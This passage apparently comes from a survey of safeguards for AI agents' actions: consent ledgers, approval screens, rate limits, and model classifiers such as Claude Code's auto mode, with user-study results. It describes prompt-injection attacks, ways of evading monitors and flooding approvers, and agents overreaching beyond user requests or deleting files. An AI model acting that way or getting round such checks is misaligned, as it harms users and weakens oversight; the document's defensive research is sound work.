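An agent can also go beyond its task one permitted step at a time. In *Runtime Authorization Consistency Checking for MCP-based Agentic Workflows*, Zhang, Lee and colleagues (2026) describe an assistant with access to a user's calendar, email and messages. The user asks it to find free meeting times from the calendar alone, without contacting anyone. It reads the calendar, searches the user's email for context, infers a conflict and sends a message to reschedule. The assistant's general permissions allow all three calls, but the user's request allowed only the calendar lookup.

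A policy that takes earlier steps into account can be much tighter. Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Sapien*, consider a user who wants to refund whoever sent them money last week. A simple list of permitted tools would let the agent pay anyone any amount. Their policy lets the agent pay only after it has read the user's transactions, and only to a sender and in an amount that appear there.

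A checker with access to the full sequence of actions can still miss violations. Zhu and Wang compared their system with such a checker, which missed 11 of 48 violations because those 11 depended on other facts, such as which resources an action affected or whether the agent's information was out of date. Their own system stopped all 48 and let all 48 matching harmless tasks finish, but it requires the user's task in a structured form that a trusted person or service has approved.

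### Recording where a file came from

The invoice paper proposes the Cumulative Consent Ledger (CCL), which combines a monitor with an approval screen. Trusted software records each tool call as an event:

*e* = (*o*, α, *R*, *E*, ρ)

Here *o* is the operation, α its actual arguments, *R* the resources involved, *E* the effects that the software observed, and ρ a reference to where the inputs came from. The software takes all of this from the calls themselves and ignores the agent's description of them. After each event, it updates its overall record:

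*S*ₜ = *F*(*S*ₜ₋₁, *e*ₜ)

The record *S* includes a lineage graph, which links files and other data to their sources. A link can mean that one file derives from another, that the agent copied data from one place to another, or that someone gained access.

Suppose the agent reads the inputs *z*₁ to *z*ₖ and then writes a new file *z*′. If *L* stands for ancestry, the monitor applies the rule

*L*(*z*′) ⊇ *L*(*z*₁) ∪ … ∪ *L*(*z*ₖ)

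So the new file keeps the ancestry of all its inputs, even if the agent used only part of one. This is as cautious as the joining rule for trust labels on single values, because both assume that any text the model read may have influenced its output.

Before a consequential action *a*, the monitor predicts its combined effect, Φ(*S*, *a*), and compares that with the user's restriction, *P*. The verdict *V*(*P*, *S*, *a*) is:

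- unknown, if the lineage graph is incomplete for *a*
- violation, if the record is complete and Φ(*S*, *a*) breaks *P*
- allowed, otherwise

In the invoice case, the record shows that the agent selected the raw rows and then wrote report.csv from them. The predicted effect is that the auditor receives a file derived from the raw rows. The auditor is a permitted recipient, but only of summary totals, so the verdict is "violation".

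Knowing that a file came from the raw rows isn't enough, because a file of totals also comes from them. The monitor therefore has to consider how the agent made the file, for example whether it added the rows up or copied them. Even then, the restriction may be ambiguous. If each supplier sent only one invoice, a table of totals per supplier contains every original amount. The paper offers no guarantee for ambiguous restrictions, unfamiliar tools or side effects that the software doesn't observe.

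The "unknown" verdict prevents a gap in the record from counting as evidence of safety. In tests by Zhang, Lyu and colleagues, an action went ahead if the software couldn't work out which protected information it involved. When the researchers spread that information across as many agents as possible, the software failed to connect the pieces in 19 of 168 cases, although no pieces were missing.

Zhang, Lee and colleagues take the opposite approach and block a step whenever the evidence for it is incomplete. On their own test suite, their check missed none of the 1,008 workflows it should have blocked, while the best simpler check missed 509. On a selection of plans that a language model wrote, it caught 92.8%. But their prototype blocks any step that depends on more than one earlier step, so it would stop an agent from combining two files into a report, a case that the ledger's ancestry rule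 handles.

### Putting the history in the approval request

The ledger's approval screen shows the user's restriction in their own words, the exact call, and the file's history. A sentence above the buttons connects them. For the invoices, it begins "The attachment was built from raw invoice rows" and adds that the agent would send this file to the approved auditor. The sentence doesn't label the action a violation, so the user still has to compare the action with the restriction. The screen highlights the events the sentence is based on, and the user can open them to check it.

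The researchers tested this design on 80 unpaid volunteers, whom they recruited through social media. They assigned 20 people to each of four interfaces:

- a conventional prompt with a short description of the action
- the same description with the exact arguments of the call
- a log with the arguments, the user's restriction and every earlier event in time order
- the ledger, which presents the same facts as the log but connects them

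Each person decided on six harmful and six harmless requests, which gave 960 decisions in total.

| Interface | Harmful requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Comprehension | Median time | Workload score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional prompt | 55.0% | 91.7% | 57.1% | 16.3 s | 27.3 |
| Exact arguments | 43.3% | 90.0% | 67.9% | 23.4 s | 31.6 |
| Log in time order | 32.5% | 87.5% | 76.7% | 38.6 s | 44.3 |
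| Ledger | 24.2% | 85.8% | 81.7% | 33.2 s | 43.0 |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. Harmful approvals fell by 22.5 percentage points when the log replaced the conventional prompt. Organising the same facts into a ledger lowered them by another 8.3 points, from 39 of 120 to 29 of 120. After adjustment for factors including differences between participants and scenarios, the estimated reduction was 7.9 points, with a 95% credible interval from a fall of 19.7 to a rise of 3.8. Because this interval includes zero, the study doesn't establish that the ledger's layout prevents harmful approvals. The evidence that the layout saves time is slightly stronger, with an estimated saving of 5.4 seconds per decision and an interval that just excludes zero.

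The ledger did not help when a violation depended on a chain of several steps. People approved 7 of 30 such requests with the ledger, the same number as with the log, though 30 decisions per interface are too few to conclude much. Users most need help with these cases, and the researchers suggest that one sentence may be too short to explain them. A small diagram or a step-by-step derivation might work better.

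The results for the conventional prompt are also a little odd, because its users refused 54 of 120 harmful requests. In the log and ledger groups, only 40 of the 120 were local violations. If the mix was the same for the conventional prompt, its users must have refused at least 14 cumulative violations, even if they refused every local one, although their screen showed neither the restriction nor the history. They also refused 8.3% of harmless requests, so general caution would explain about seven of the 14. The short descriptions may have contained other hints, in which case users would approve a well-disguised request more than 55.0% of the time.

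### When one request in a hundred is harmful

Half the requests in the study were harmful, which is far more than most users would see. Suppose instead that an agent makes 1,000 requests, of which 10 are harmful, and that people approve each kind at the same rates as in the study. Then

harmful approvals = 10 × (share of harmful requests approved)

harmless refusals = 990 × (1 − share of harmless requests approved)

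For the conventional prompt, this gives 10 × 0.550 = 5.5 harmful approvals and 990 × 0.083 ≈ 82 harmless refusals. The results for all four interfaces are:

| Interface | Harmful requests approved, of 10 | Harmless requests refused, of 990 |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional prompt | 5.5 | 82 |
| Exact arguments | 4.3 | 99 |
| Log in time order | 3.3 | 124 |
| Ledger | 2.4 | 140 |

Compared with the conventional prompt, the ledger stops about three more harmful actions and holds up about 58 more harmless ones, or roughly 19 for each additional harmful action stopped. That is worthwhile if the harmful action would empty a bank account, but not if the user could easily undo it. With either interface, only about one refusal in 20 stops something harmful. At the median times in the study, 1,000 decisions would take about nine hours with the ledger and four and a half with the conventional prompt.

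The rates would probably change, though. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) reviews evidence that people, including trained radiologists and airport screeners, miss more targets when targets are rare. With only 10 harmful requests in 1,000, users of every interface might therefore approve a larger share of the harmful ones. They might also refuse fewer harmless requests, because they would come to expect most requests to be fine. Becker and colleagues reduced misses in their experiments by mixing in extra targets, but mostly for targets that resembled the added ones. Their participants were looking for letters on a screen, so the effect on approvals could be larger or smaller.

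### Letting the monitor block actions

The ledger's monitor can also block actions without human input. The researchers first tested it on 240 scripted requests. Of the 120 violations, it flagged 107 (a recall of 89.2%), missed seven and returned "unknown" for six. It caught 95.0% of local violations and 86.2% of cumulative ones. Among the 120 harmless requests, it raised five false alarms and returned "unknown" twice.

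At these rates, if 10 requests in 1,000 were harmful and the monitor blocked both violations and unknowns, it would let through about 0.6 harmful requests and block about 58 harmless ones. With every interface, people let through more harmful requests and blocked more harmless ones than the monitor did. The comparison is rough because the two tests used different cases, but it supports the researchers' suggestion to let the monitor block clear violations and ask a person only about the unknowns. At the same rates, the user would see about 17 requests instead of 1,000. The monitor would still block about 41 harmless requests, so the user would need a way to get those actions done.

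The researchers then used the monitor to control two agents built on small open models. The agents attempted the same harmful actions with and without it.

| Agent | Monitor | Harmful actions executed, of 120 attack runs | Harmless tasks completed, of 120 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | off | 52 | 104 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | on | 6 | 100 |
| Qwen3-8B | off | 58 | 110 |
| Qwen3-8B | on | 7 | 106 |

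Both agents took almost 90% fewer harmful actions but completed four fewer harmless tasks. The 120 attack runs used only 24 attack templates, each repeated five times, so they are weaker evidence than 120 different attacks would be.

To find out which parts of the monitor mattered, the researchers removed them one at a time. They also tried a fixed set of attacks designed to get around the monitor, and a version in which it received only partial records. These results are for the Llama agent:

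| Version | Cumulative violations caught, of 80 | False alarms, of 120 | Harmful actions executed, of 120 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full monitor | 69 | 5 | 6 |
| No lineage links | 48 | 6 | 18 |
| No record of earlier steps | 16 | 3 | 31 |
| No comparison with the user's restriction | 30 | 15 | 27 |
| Attacks designed for the monitor | 60 | 5 | 12 |
| Partial records | 51 | 8 | 8 |

Without the user's restriction, the monitor caught fewer than half as many violations and raised three times as many false alarms. General warnings about sensitive actions are therefore a poor substitute for knowing what the user wanted. But many users won't think to state a restriction. Tiffany and colleagues have a language model write the policy from the user's request before the agent reads any untrusted content. The user then doesn't have to state restrictions separately, but a vague request produces a loose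 policy.

With partial records, the monitor's recall on cumulative violations fell from 86.2% to 63.8%, but the agent executed only two more harmful actions because the monitor also blocks unknown actions. The agent also completed fewer of its harmless tasks, 76.7% compared with 83.3% when the records were complete. A company whose tools don't report everything they do could therefore face constant pressure to let unknown actions through, which would remove much of the protection.

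### Splitting a large action into small ones

If only payments above a certain amount need approval, an attacker can have the agent make many smaller ones, and the user may never see an approval request.

The usual answer is to limit the total over a period of time. By default, the gateway that Kodathala and colleagues built allows each user's agents five actions or 200 US dollars in 600 seconds, not counting actions that only read data. Suppose the agents have already carried out *k* actions in the last ten minutes, with amounts *a*₁ to *a*ₖ. A new action of amount *a* then needs fresh approval if

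*k* + 1 > 5 or *a*₁ + … + *a*ₖ + *a* > 200

A standing grant can't satisfy this requirement. In scripted tests without human participants, splitting a payment always succeeded when the gateway had no such limit and never succeeded when it did.

A time window limits how fast money can leave the account, but not the total amount. An attacker who stayed just within the limit of 200 dollars every ten minutes could take 1,200 dollars an hour, or 28,800 a day. Each payment would have to be small enough to need no approval and go to an existing payee, because the gateway also checks for new payees. A second limit over a day or a month would reduce the possible loss, but stricter limits also interrupt more ordinary work. An agent that sends ten meeting invitations in a row would already exceed the default limit of five actions.

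*Exemptions from Strong Customer Authentication*, a chapter of the European payment regulation behind dynamic linking, lets a customer make contactless payments of up to 50 euros each without authenticating. The exemption ends when the payments made since the customer last authenticated exceed 150 euros in total or five in number. Only a new authentication resets the count, so a thief can't get around the limit by waiting.

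The EBA has confirmed that a payment provider may apply just one of these two limits. If it limits only the number of payments, a thief with a stolen card can spend 250 euros in five payments of 50 euros. If it limits only the total amount, the thief can make 150 payments of one euro. The gateway's window avoids both gaps by checking both the number and the total.

A cap on money doesn't stop an agent from leaking data in small pieces. The agent could send the raw invoice rows to the auditor in three short emails and stay within both of the gateway's default limits. A lineage record would still show that each email contained data from those rows.

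When a limit triggers an approval request, the request should list the earlier actions and their total. Otherwise, the user sees only the latest action, such as a sixth small payment, which looks as harmless as the first.

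## What people do when asked to approve

Software can show an accurate request on a protected screen and tie the answer to one action, but the person still has to read and judge the request. Researchers studied how people respond to warnings and consent dialogs long before agents existed. In 2026, several groups published similar studies of people who supervise agents.

### Earlier research on warnings and consent dialogs

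*Trained to Accept?* (Böhme and Köpsell, 2010) tested consent dialogs on more than 80,000 users of an online privacy tool and concluded that software licence agreements had trained even these privacy-minded people to click "accept" on any dialog that looked like one. *Android Permissions* (Felt and colleagues, 2012) found that only 17% of participants paid attention to an app's permissions while installing it. Of the 308 people in its online survey, 3% correctly answered all three questions about what permissions meant.

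*Alice in Warningland* (Akhawe and Felt, 2013) reported more encouraging results from over 25 million security warnings that Firefox and Chrome had shown to real users. People continued past only about a tenth of Firefox's malware and phishing warnings and a quarter of Chrome's. They continued past a third of Firefox's warnings about websites' security certificates, but 70.2% of Chrome's. The browsers' users may also have differed, but a gap this large suggests that design matters. Felt and others later redesigned Chrome's certificate warning to steer people towards the safe choice. According to *Improving SSL Warnings* (2015), many more people then turned back, even though the new text failed to make them understand the threat.

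An approval request is harder to design than a malware warning. A browser can reserve its warning for pages it has good reason to suspect, so "go back" is nearly always the right answer. Most of an agent's requests concern something the user wants done, so the interface can't safely recommend the same answer every time. Agents also ask far more often, and *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) notes in its review of research on warnings that repeated exposure can reduce attention.

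### Approving each action or setting rules in advance

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) compared three ways of controlling an agent. The 113 participants lived in the United States and worked outside the software industry. Each supervised a simulated agent through the same day of 18 actions, which included sorting an inbox and arranging a trip to the airport. The user's tasks required 11 of the actions. The other seven were overreach: actions beyond what the user had asked for. The agent overreached without any prompt injection.

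Participants worked in one of three groups:

- 34 people approved or refused every action.
- 44 people decided only on the ten actions that a language model had flagged for review, which included all seven overreach actions.
- 35 people first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and accessing private information. They then decided on the actions that fell under "ask".

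| | Approve every action | Model review first | User-written rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Requests per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Total time, including setting rules | 142 s | 120 s | 129 s |

The 39.6% is calculated from Yan's counts. After adjustment, user-written rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than requiring approval for every action (95% confidence interval, 8.1 to 32.1 points). They blocked 14.5 points less than model review, but that difference was no longer statistically reliable after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons. Rules reduced the number of requests but did not reliably save time. In all three groups, the agent completed most of the required actions.

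The rules had so little effect because most of them only required the agent to ask before acting. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, "never" for 16 and "allow" for 10. They usually said yes when the agent asked. Of the 148 overreach actions that went ahead in this group, participants approved 133 when asked, and the other 15 ran automatically under an "allow" rule.

The next table shows how often people approved each overreach action when the agent asked. The last column includes only people whose rule for that kind of action was "ask".

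| Overreach action | Approve every action | Model review first | User-written rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call the airport to confirm the flight | 88% | 84% | 100% |
| Add travel insurance for $12 | 35% | 50% | 61% |
| Permanently delete an old timesheet | 35% | 36% | 59% |
| Read recent bank transactions | 35% | 41% | 65% |
| Post publicly that the user is travelling | 21% | 30% | 48% |
| Buy an airport lounge pass for $25 | 32% | 39% | 61% |
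| Read private messages | 35% | 43% | 74% |
| All seven | 40% | 46% | 67% |

The last column exaggerates the effect of the rules, because the strictest people had chosen "never" and so don't appear in it. But that can't explain the whole difference. When automatic decisions are included, 60% of overreach actions went ahead with user-written rules, compared with 40% when people were asked to approve every action. The experiment doesn't show why people who had written rules approved more. They may have felt they had already been careful.

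Approving an overreach action is not always a mistake. Almost everyone let the agent call the airport, and some participants may have wanted the insurance. Without the airport call, the approval rates fall to 32%, 40% and 61%. Comparing approvals with what participants said before the simulated day began gives better evidence of inconsistency. In the rules group, 56 requests were for an action that the participant had said the assistant should never take, and participants approved 24 of them.

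The clearest missed opportunity to prevent overreach was the rule for private data. None of the user's tasks required access to it, so a "never" rule would have prevented two kinds of overreach without blocking any of them. Only 10 of 35 people chose "never", while 23 chose "ask", which was reasonable because they didn't know what tasks would come up. *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) found similar difficulties among 205 people deciding which data a hypothetical assistant could share, who often granted too much access or too little.

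Yan assigned the first participants at random but later recruited more people for the rules group alone. In the original random sample, which had only 16 people in that group, the difference from approving every action was slightly larger, at 25.0 points. The participants had no real money or messages at stake.

The result is still discouraging for approval gates because the conditions were favourable. The requests described each action accurately and in plain language, including the data, recipient or amount involved, and no attacker had tried to make the action look like part of the task. Participants in all three groups felt equally in control, so feeling in control is a poor guide to how much protection a design gives.

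### Noticing deception without a request

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Are You Sure?*, studied whether people notice when an attacker has compromised their agent. They gave 303 participants realistic work, such as choosing the best job applicant or handling email, and avoided anything that would make them suspicious. Each of the nine scenarios contained an attack, which was in material the agent read in five scenarios, in the agent's memory in three, and in a tool in one.

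Only 8.6% of participants (about 26 people) perceived an attack, and 2.7% (about eight) correctly identified one. Beforehand, 75.3% had felt confident that they could recognise the risks of AI. Technical experts often did worse than others. Li and colleagues attribute this to experts trusting the agent's process and paying less attention to its content. People with a "security mindset", a habit of scepticism and independent judgement, perceived attacks at a 39.5% higher rate, though most of them still missed the attack if that increase is relative.

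Participants in Yan's experiment blocked far more than 8.6% of the overreach, which suggests that a request naming the action helps people notice it, but the two experiments are too different to compare directly. Some of the attacks in *Are You Sure?* would also never reach an approval gate. In one scenario, a hidden note in a résumé leads the agent to recommend the wrong applicant without making a consequential tool call, so the user has nothing to approve.

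The experiment also tested security warnings. These often made participants trust the agent more, because participants took them as a sign of openness. Li and colleagues conclude that a warning should interrupt the user's work and make the facts quick to check. For the email with the blind copy, that would mean stopping the user and showing both addresses. A general notice that agents can make mistakes might only reassure the user.

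### Reviewing an agent's work faster but no better

More detail about what the agent did doesn't always help. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies, each with 12 people using Magentic-UI, a web-browsing agent that lists its steps as it works. In the first, participants and the agent together got one of nine attempts wrong when ordering a pizza, five of ten when collecting recipes, and ten of twelve when working out whether annual aquarium passes would save money.

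One participant added two side dishes to the pizza order. The agent's log listed three items in the cart, and the participant believed it, but the cart in the browser held only two. The browser was next to the log in the same interface.

The researchers then tried different summaries of the agent's work. People found the fewest errors with a flowchart of the process and the most with a summary organised around the task's requirements. For the final study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues built an interface that lists those requirements along with the assumptions the agent had made. They report the effects as Hedges' *g*, the difference between two averages measured in standard deviations:

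| Outcome with the new interface | Hedges' *g* |
|---|---|
| Time taken to find errors | −0.65 (faster) |
| Accuracy | 0.18 (no meaningful change) |
| Confidence in the agent when participants missed an error | 0.85 (higher) |

People worked faster and were more confident when they were wrong. The study had only 12 participants, so it could have missed a real improvement in accuracy, and participants checked finished answers instead of approving actions. But when people in these studies accepted a wrong answer, they often said the agent's process had seemed reasonable. People could approve a wrong action for the same reason if the approval request includes the agent's explanation.

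More detail did help in the four-interface study described earlier. The fuller screens included the user's own restriction, so people could check the action against it, whereas a flowchart of the agent's steps doesn't give them anything to check against.

People who supervise an agent may also overlook what is on a web page. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) describes a two-phase experiment in which agents operated graphical interfaces containing dark patterns. These are designs that push visitors into choices they wouldn't otherwise make, such as accepting an unwanted subscription. The agents often fell for them because they put finishing the task ahead of protecting the user. Human oversight increased supervisors' mental load and narrowed their attention, so they missed things outside their focus.

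### What developers say they do

*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents about how often they approved seven types of action without close review. Of these, 130 (64%) often did so for at least one type. The proportion ranged from 21% for reading passwords and other sensitive files to 36% for using the internet or connected tools.

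Developers who carefully reviewed an agent's code were about as likely as others to approve its actions without close review. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61% often did so for some type of action, compared with 67% of the others, and chance could easily explain that gap. Code review can miss harmful actions, because a command can delete data or send a secret elsewhere without leaving any trace in the code.

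Developers who knew about the risks weren't more careful when approving actions either. Of those who knew of at least one security or privacy incident or worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved something without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. The difference remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how long and how often people had used agents. Knowing about incidents probably doesn't cause carelessness. People who rely heavily on agents may both hear about more problems and approve more requests, and the adjustment may not have fully captured that.

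Developers who inspected diffs, which show what changed in each file, were less likely to approve four of the seven types of action without careful review, including destructive commands and reading secrets. These developers may simply be more careful, but a diff also gives them something concrete to look at.

All these answers are self-reported, and the sample doesn't represent developers in general. The researchers recruited mainly through LinkedIn and the survey site Prolific, and kept 203 of 583 submissions after removing duplicates, rushed answers and other doubtful responses.

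Salerno and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners between June and August 2026, and then surveyed 115 more, about how they decide whether to approve an agent's actions. Participants considered the scope and risk of an action, whether it fitted the task, how well they knew the agent and where it was running. They checked less closely when they trusted the agent or were short of time. They understood agents mainly through what they could see, such as file changes and logs, and were less sure what happened to their data. An attacker who wants to avoid attention would therefore do best to choose an action that fits the task and leaves nothing unusual on the screen.

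### When users have switched the requests off

In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) collected 290 public reports of coding agents misusing their access to files, from February 2024 to March 2026. In 158 of these, the agent had done confirmed harm, such as deleting a user's documents. The others were demonstrated attacks or weaknesses. A report could have several causes. The model's behaviour contributed to 168, failures in the agent's software to 218, and the user's review to 105.

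In 80 of those 105 reports, the user had turned on automatic approval, so the agent never asked. In 31, the request gave the user too little information, and a few reports involved both problems. For example, a request to run an ordinary setup script looks routine, but the script can contain any code. Better wording might have helped in the 31 reports, but not in most of the 80, because the user never saw a request.

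These counts don't show how often approval fails, because people report disasters but not the requests they correctly refused. They do show that the number of requests is itself a safety problem, because people who get too many may turn all of them off. Zhong and colleagues say that a session can involve hundreds of requests. They also found that users disabled the sandbox, the environment that limits what a command can access, after repeated requests to rerun a blocked command outside it.

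Published data from vendors is harder to interpret. Wu and colleagues cite records from millions of Claude Code sessions, in which experienced users allowed automatic approval more often but also interrupted the agent more often. These users may be watching the agent's work instead of approving each action. Watching can catch a slow mistake, such as a poor program design, but a single harmful command may finish before anyone can react.

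Zhong and colleagues propose moving most of the review to the end. Their filesystem, YoloFS, holds back an agent's changes until the user accepts them, and requires approval in advance only for sensitive access, such as reading the key to a server. On 112 routine tasks, agents with YoloFS matched the usual success rate of 99% and needed fewer interactions with the user. On 11 tasks with hidden side effects, the agents noticed and undid the damage in eight. In the other three, YoloFS held back the changes, so the user could still reject them.

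This works for files because the software can restore them. It can't recall an email or a leaked password, so actions that send email or could reveal a password still need approval in advance. The final review is also an approval request that covers a whole session's changes at once, so a tired user could accept them without reading.

### Approval fatigue and flooding

Approval fatigue is the decline in attention that comes with many approval requests. It can develop on its own, but an attacker can also cause it. In some attacks on login systems, someone who has stolen a password sends request after request to the owner's phone until the owner taps "yes". Kodathala and colleagues point out that a compromised agent could do the same to its user.

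Even without fatigue, repeated attempts help the attacker. Suppose the approver wrongly allows each harmful request with probability *e*, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of *n* requests succeeds is

*P* = 1 − (1 − *e*)ⁿ

| Chance of wrongly allowing one request | After 1 request | After 3 requests | After 20 requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 3% | 18% |
| 5% | 5% | 14% | 64% |
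| 20% | 20% | 49% | 99% |

A rate limit keeps *n* small by capping how many requests an agent can make in a given time, and a lockout does so by stopping the agent from asking again after several refusals. Besides the caps and lockout described earlier, Kodathala and colleagues' gateway combines identical requests into one and accepts at most six calls a minute from each session. Its lockout comes after three refusals, so an attacker gets about three attempts.

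In their tests, flooding succeeded in every trial without limits and in 45% to 60% of trials with limits, depending on the settings. Each figure comes from only 20 trials, and the 95% confidence interval for the default settings ran from 39% to 78%. The approver was a program with assumed error rates, so these figures don't estimate how often a person would give in. For example, the program had a 20% chance of missing a change to the part of an email address before the @ sign. At that rate, the formula above gives a 49% chance that at least one of three attempts would succeed, which is close to the measured result.

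To lower the risk further, a designer would have to reduce the number of attempts or the chance of error on each one. A lockout after one refusal would leave the attacker a single attempt, but it would also stop the agent whenever the user refused an action the agent had proposed by mistake. Someone then has to decide when the agent may ask again. If the agent can start a new session after a lockout, the attacker may get more attempts, so a limit per user matters as well as a limit per session.

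Kodathala and colleagues also simulated fatigue over sessions of ten tasks, in which every request made the approver more likely to accept the next one. Attacks succeeded in 35% of sessions when the agent asked about every action and in 62% when it never asked. When it asked only about amounts and new payees, the rate was 31%, and 25 of those 31 percentage points came from actions it no longer asked about. Asking less therefore made the simulated approver much better at stopping the attacks it saw, but let more attacks through unseen. The ranking of the three policies changed under different assumptions about fatigue.

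A system could also learn from the user's answers. Yan suggests that after several approvals for the same recipient, the system could ask the user to confirm a narrow rule for that recipient. Salerno and colleagues warn against treating repeated approvals as a stable preference, because the user may only be tired. An attacker could exploit this mistake by having the agent make harmless requests until the system offers a rule. Confirmation helps only if the user gives the rule more thought than they gave the requests.

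### When harmful requests are rare

Harmful or unwanted actions were common in all of these experiments. In Yan's study, seven of 18 actions were overreach, and people in the model-review group saw seven in ten requests. Every scenario in *Are You Sure?* contained an attack. Someone using an agent at work might approve thousands of legitimate requests before a harmful one appears.

If one request in 1,000 is harmful, a person who approves everything without reading is right 99.9% of the time. They get little feedback that would teach them to be more careful, and they may not notice when they approve the harmful request. In the file-damage reports where Zhong and colleagues could tell whether the user had noticed the harm, 10% of users found out only later and 8% remained unaware. Those percentages probably understate the problem, because people seldom report damage they haven't noticed.

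Researchers make harmful requests common in their studies because testing rare ones would take too long. If one request in 1,000 were harmful, they would need 50,000 requests for each interface to observe 50 decisions about harmful ones. People who approved every action in Yan's study took about eight seconds each time. At that pace, each interface would need roughly 110 hours of participants' time, and most participants would never see a harmful request in a one-hour session.

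Laboratory studies can still compare designs. When researchers assign people to designs at random and show everyone the same actions, a difference in approvals probably comes from the design. Yan's result is therefore good evidence that "ask" rules don't protect people as well as they might expect. But people at work wouldn't necessarily approve 40% of harmful requests. They might be more careful with their own money, or much less careful after months of harmless requests.

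The ranking of designs could change too. The more detailed screens in the four-interface study took longer to read, and participants had a reason to take that time because they knew they were there to make decisions. A developer who has seen hundreds of harmless requests might skip the details, and the more detailed screen would then protect them no better than the short one.

Approval records from real products don't show by themselves how well users judge requests. If a company reported that its users approved 99% of requests, the users could have been careless, or 99% of the requests could have been fine. To tell these apart, someone has to know which requests the users should have refused. A company could occasionally insert a harmless test request that a careful user would refuse, much like the targets Becker and colleagues added in their visual-search experiments. It would have to tell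 users about the practice and make sure that an approved test never ran. The tests would also need to resemble real attacks.

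## Language models as approvers

Some vendors now let a language model handle some approvals because people approve almost every request. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users of the company's coding agent approve 97% of its permission requests. They reject 39% of the plans it proposes, so they can refuse when a request seems worth reading. Most of the approved requests were probably harmless, but a quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips the requests.

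In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) tried five commercial agents from Anthropic and OpenAI in May and June 2026. Users often had to choose between frequent approval requests and a model reviewer that gave them little transparency or control.

An approver has to notice harmful actions, and a model might do this better than a person who has stopped reading the approval requests. An approver also consents on behalf of whoever owns the money or files, which a model can't do unless the owner has delegated that authority. So whether a model's approval may replace a person's depends partly on how well the model detects harm and partly on whether the approval step is meant to catch harm, obtain consent, or both.

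### Claude Code's auto mode

Anthropic released auto mode as a research preview in March 2026, as it announced in Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026), and made it the default on most paid plans in August. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), interactive sessions on every plan now start in auto mode, from version 2.1.283 onwards. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes how it decides:

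1. Fixed rules let low-risk actions run, such as reading files or editing them inside the project. The user's own narrow permissions still apply, but auto mode suspends any that are broad enough to allow arbitrary code.
2. Other actions, including shell commands and web requests, go to a classifier, a language model that decides whether to block them. Its first pass gives a yes or no without reasoning and leans towards blocking.
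3. If the first pass flags an action, the model reasons about it and makes the final decision.
4. The agent gets each refusal with a reason, and looks for a safer way to continue.

The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. It doesn't receive the agent's own text, which might persuade it to make a bad decision, or tool results, which may contain injected instructions. A separate check scans tool results and warns the agent about suspicious ones. When Anthropic added the agent's text and the tool results, the classifier got worse at catching actions that went beyond the user's request. When Anthropic instead removed the user's messages, leaving only the tool calls, the classifier missed the fewest harmful actions but blocked actions the user had plainly asked for.

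Other research supports withholding the agent's explanations. Kodathala and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Za and colleagues in which monitoring models approved more policy violations when the agent justified them.

This leaves the classifier unable to determine where a value came from. In the blind-copy case, its input would show that the user asked for an email to the boss and that the call has two recipients, but not that a stranger's document supplied the second one. The classifier could still refuse the call, because its instructions treat anything the agent chooses on its own as unauthorised. A trust label on the address would give the classifier more information without exposing it to the document.

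An agent can also delegate work to a second agent, which receives the first agent's instruction as a "user message" that looks fully authorised. Peters-Gill and colleagues exploited the same confusion between agent and user messages in their test of CaMeL. To guard against this, auto mode checks the instruction before the first agent hands it over and, after the second agent finishes, reviews its actions.

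After the classifier refuses three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. If no user is present, Claude Code stops. The agent can also ask the user after any refusal. The classifier should never approve sending code or secrets to an outside destination, so a user who wants to do this must leave auto mode or run the command themselves. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves.

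### Chrome's User Alignment Critic

Google's browser agent has a second model that checks its actions, which Parker (2025) calls the User Alignment Critic in *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome*. After the main model plans an action, the critic decides whether the action serves the user's stated goal. The critic receives only metadata about the action and no unfiltered web content, so a hostile page can't give it instructions directly. If the critic rejects an action, the main model gets feedback and tries again. After repeated failures, the main model can hand control back to the user. Google Cloud describes the same arrangement for Chrome's auto browse feature.

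Parker doesn't list what the metadata contains. If it included a button's label, the page's author would still have some influence. In the tests of the Verifiable Action Card, for example, a button labeled "Save draft" transferred money.

For the most serious actions, Chrome seeks the user's approval as well as the critic's. It asks before the agent opens certain sensitive sites, such as banks, which it identifies from a fixed list. It also asks before the agent signs in with a saved password. Before a purchase, a payment or a message, the agent "will try to pause" and either get permission or have the user complete the step. That wording doesn't guarantee a pause, and Parker says the checks behind these confirmations are partly model-based.

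In auto mode, by contrast, a command the classifier approves normally runs without further review, even if the approval was a mistake.

### Fifteen models, shown the narration or the card

In October 2026, Kodathala and colleagues reported a test of how much a model approver's judgment depends on the text it is given. They gave 15 models from nine vendors a set of 23 harmful requests and 11 harmless ones that resembled the attacks. Each model judged every request four times from the agent's narration alone and four times from a card that their gateway generates from the action.

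| What the model read | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's narration | 30% | 0% |
| The card written from the action | 98% | 16% |
| The card, not counting refusals that mention placeholder text | at least 92% | 2% |

The blind-copy email was one of the harmful requests. All 15 models approved it when shown the narration and refused it when shown the card. One model approved the email from the narration because "The action matches the user's request exactly", then refused it from the card because of the extra recipient.

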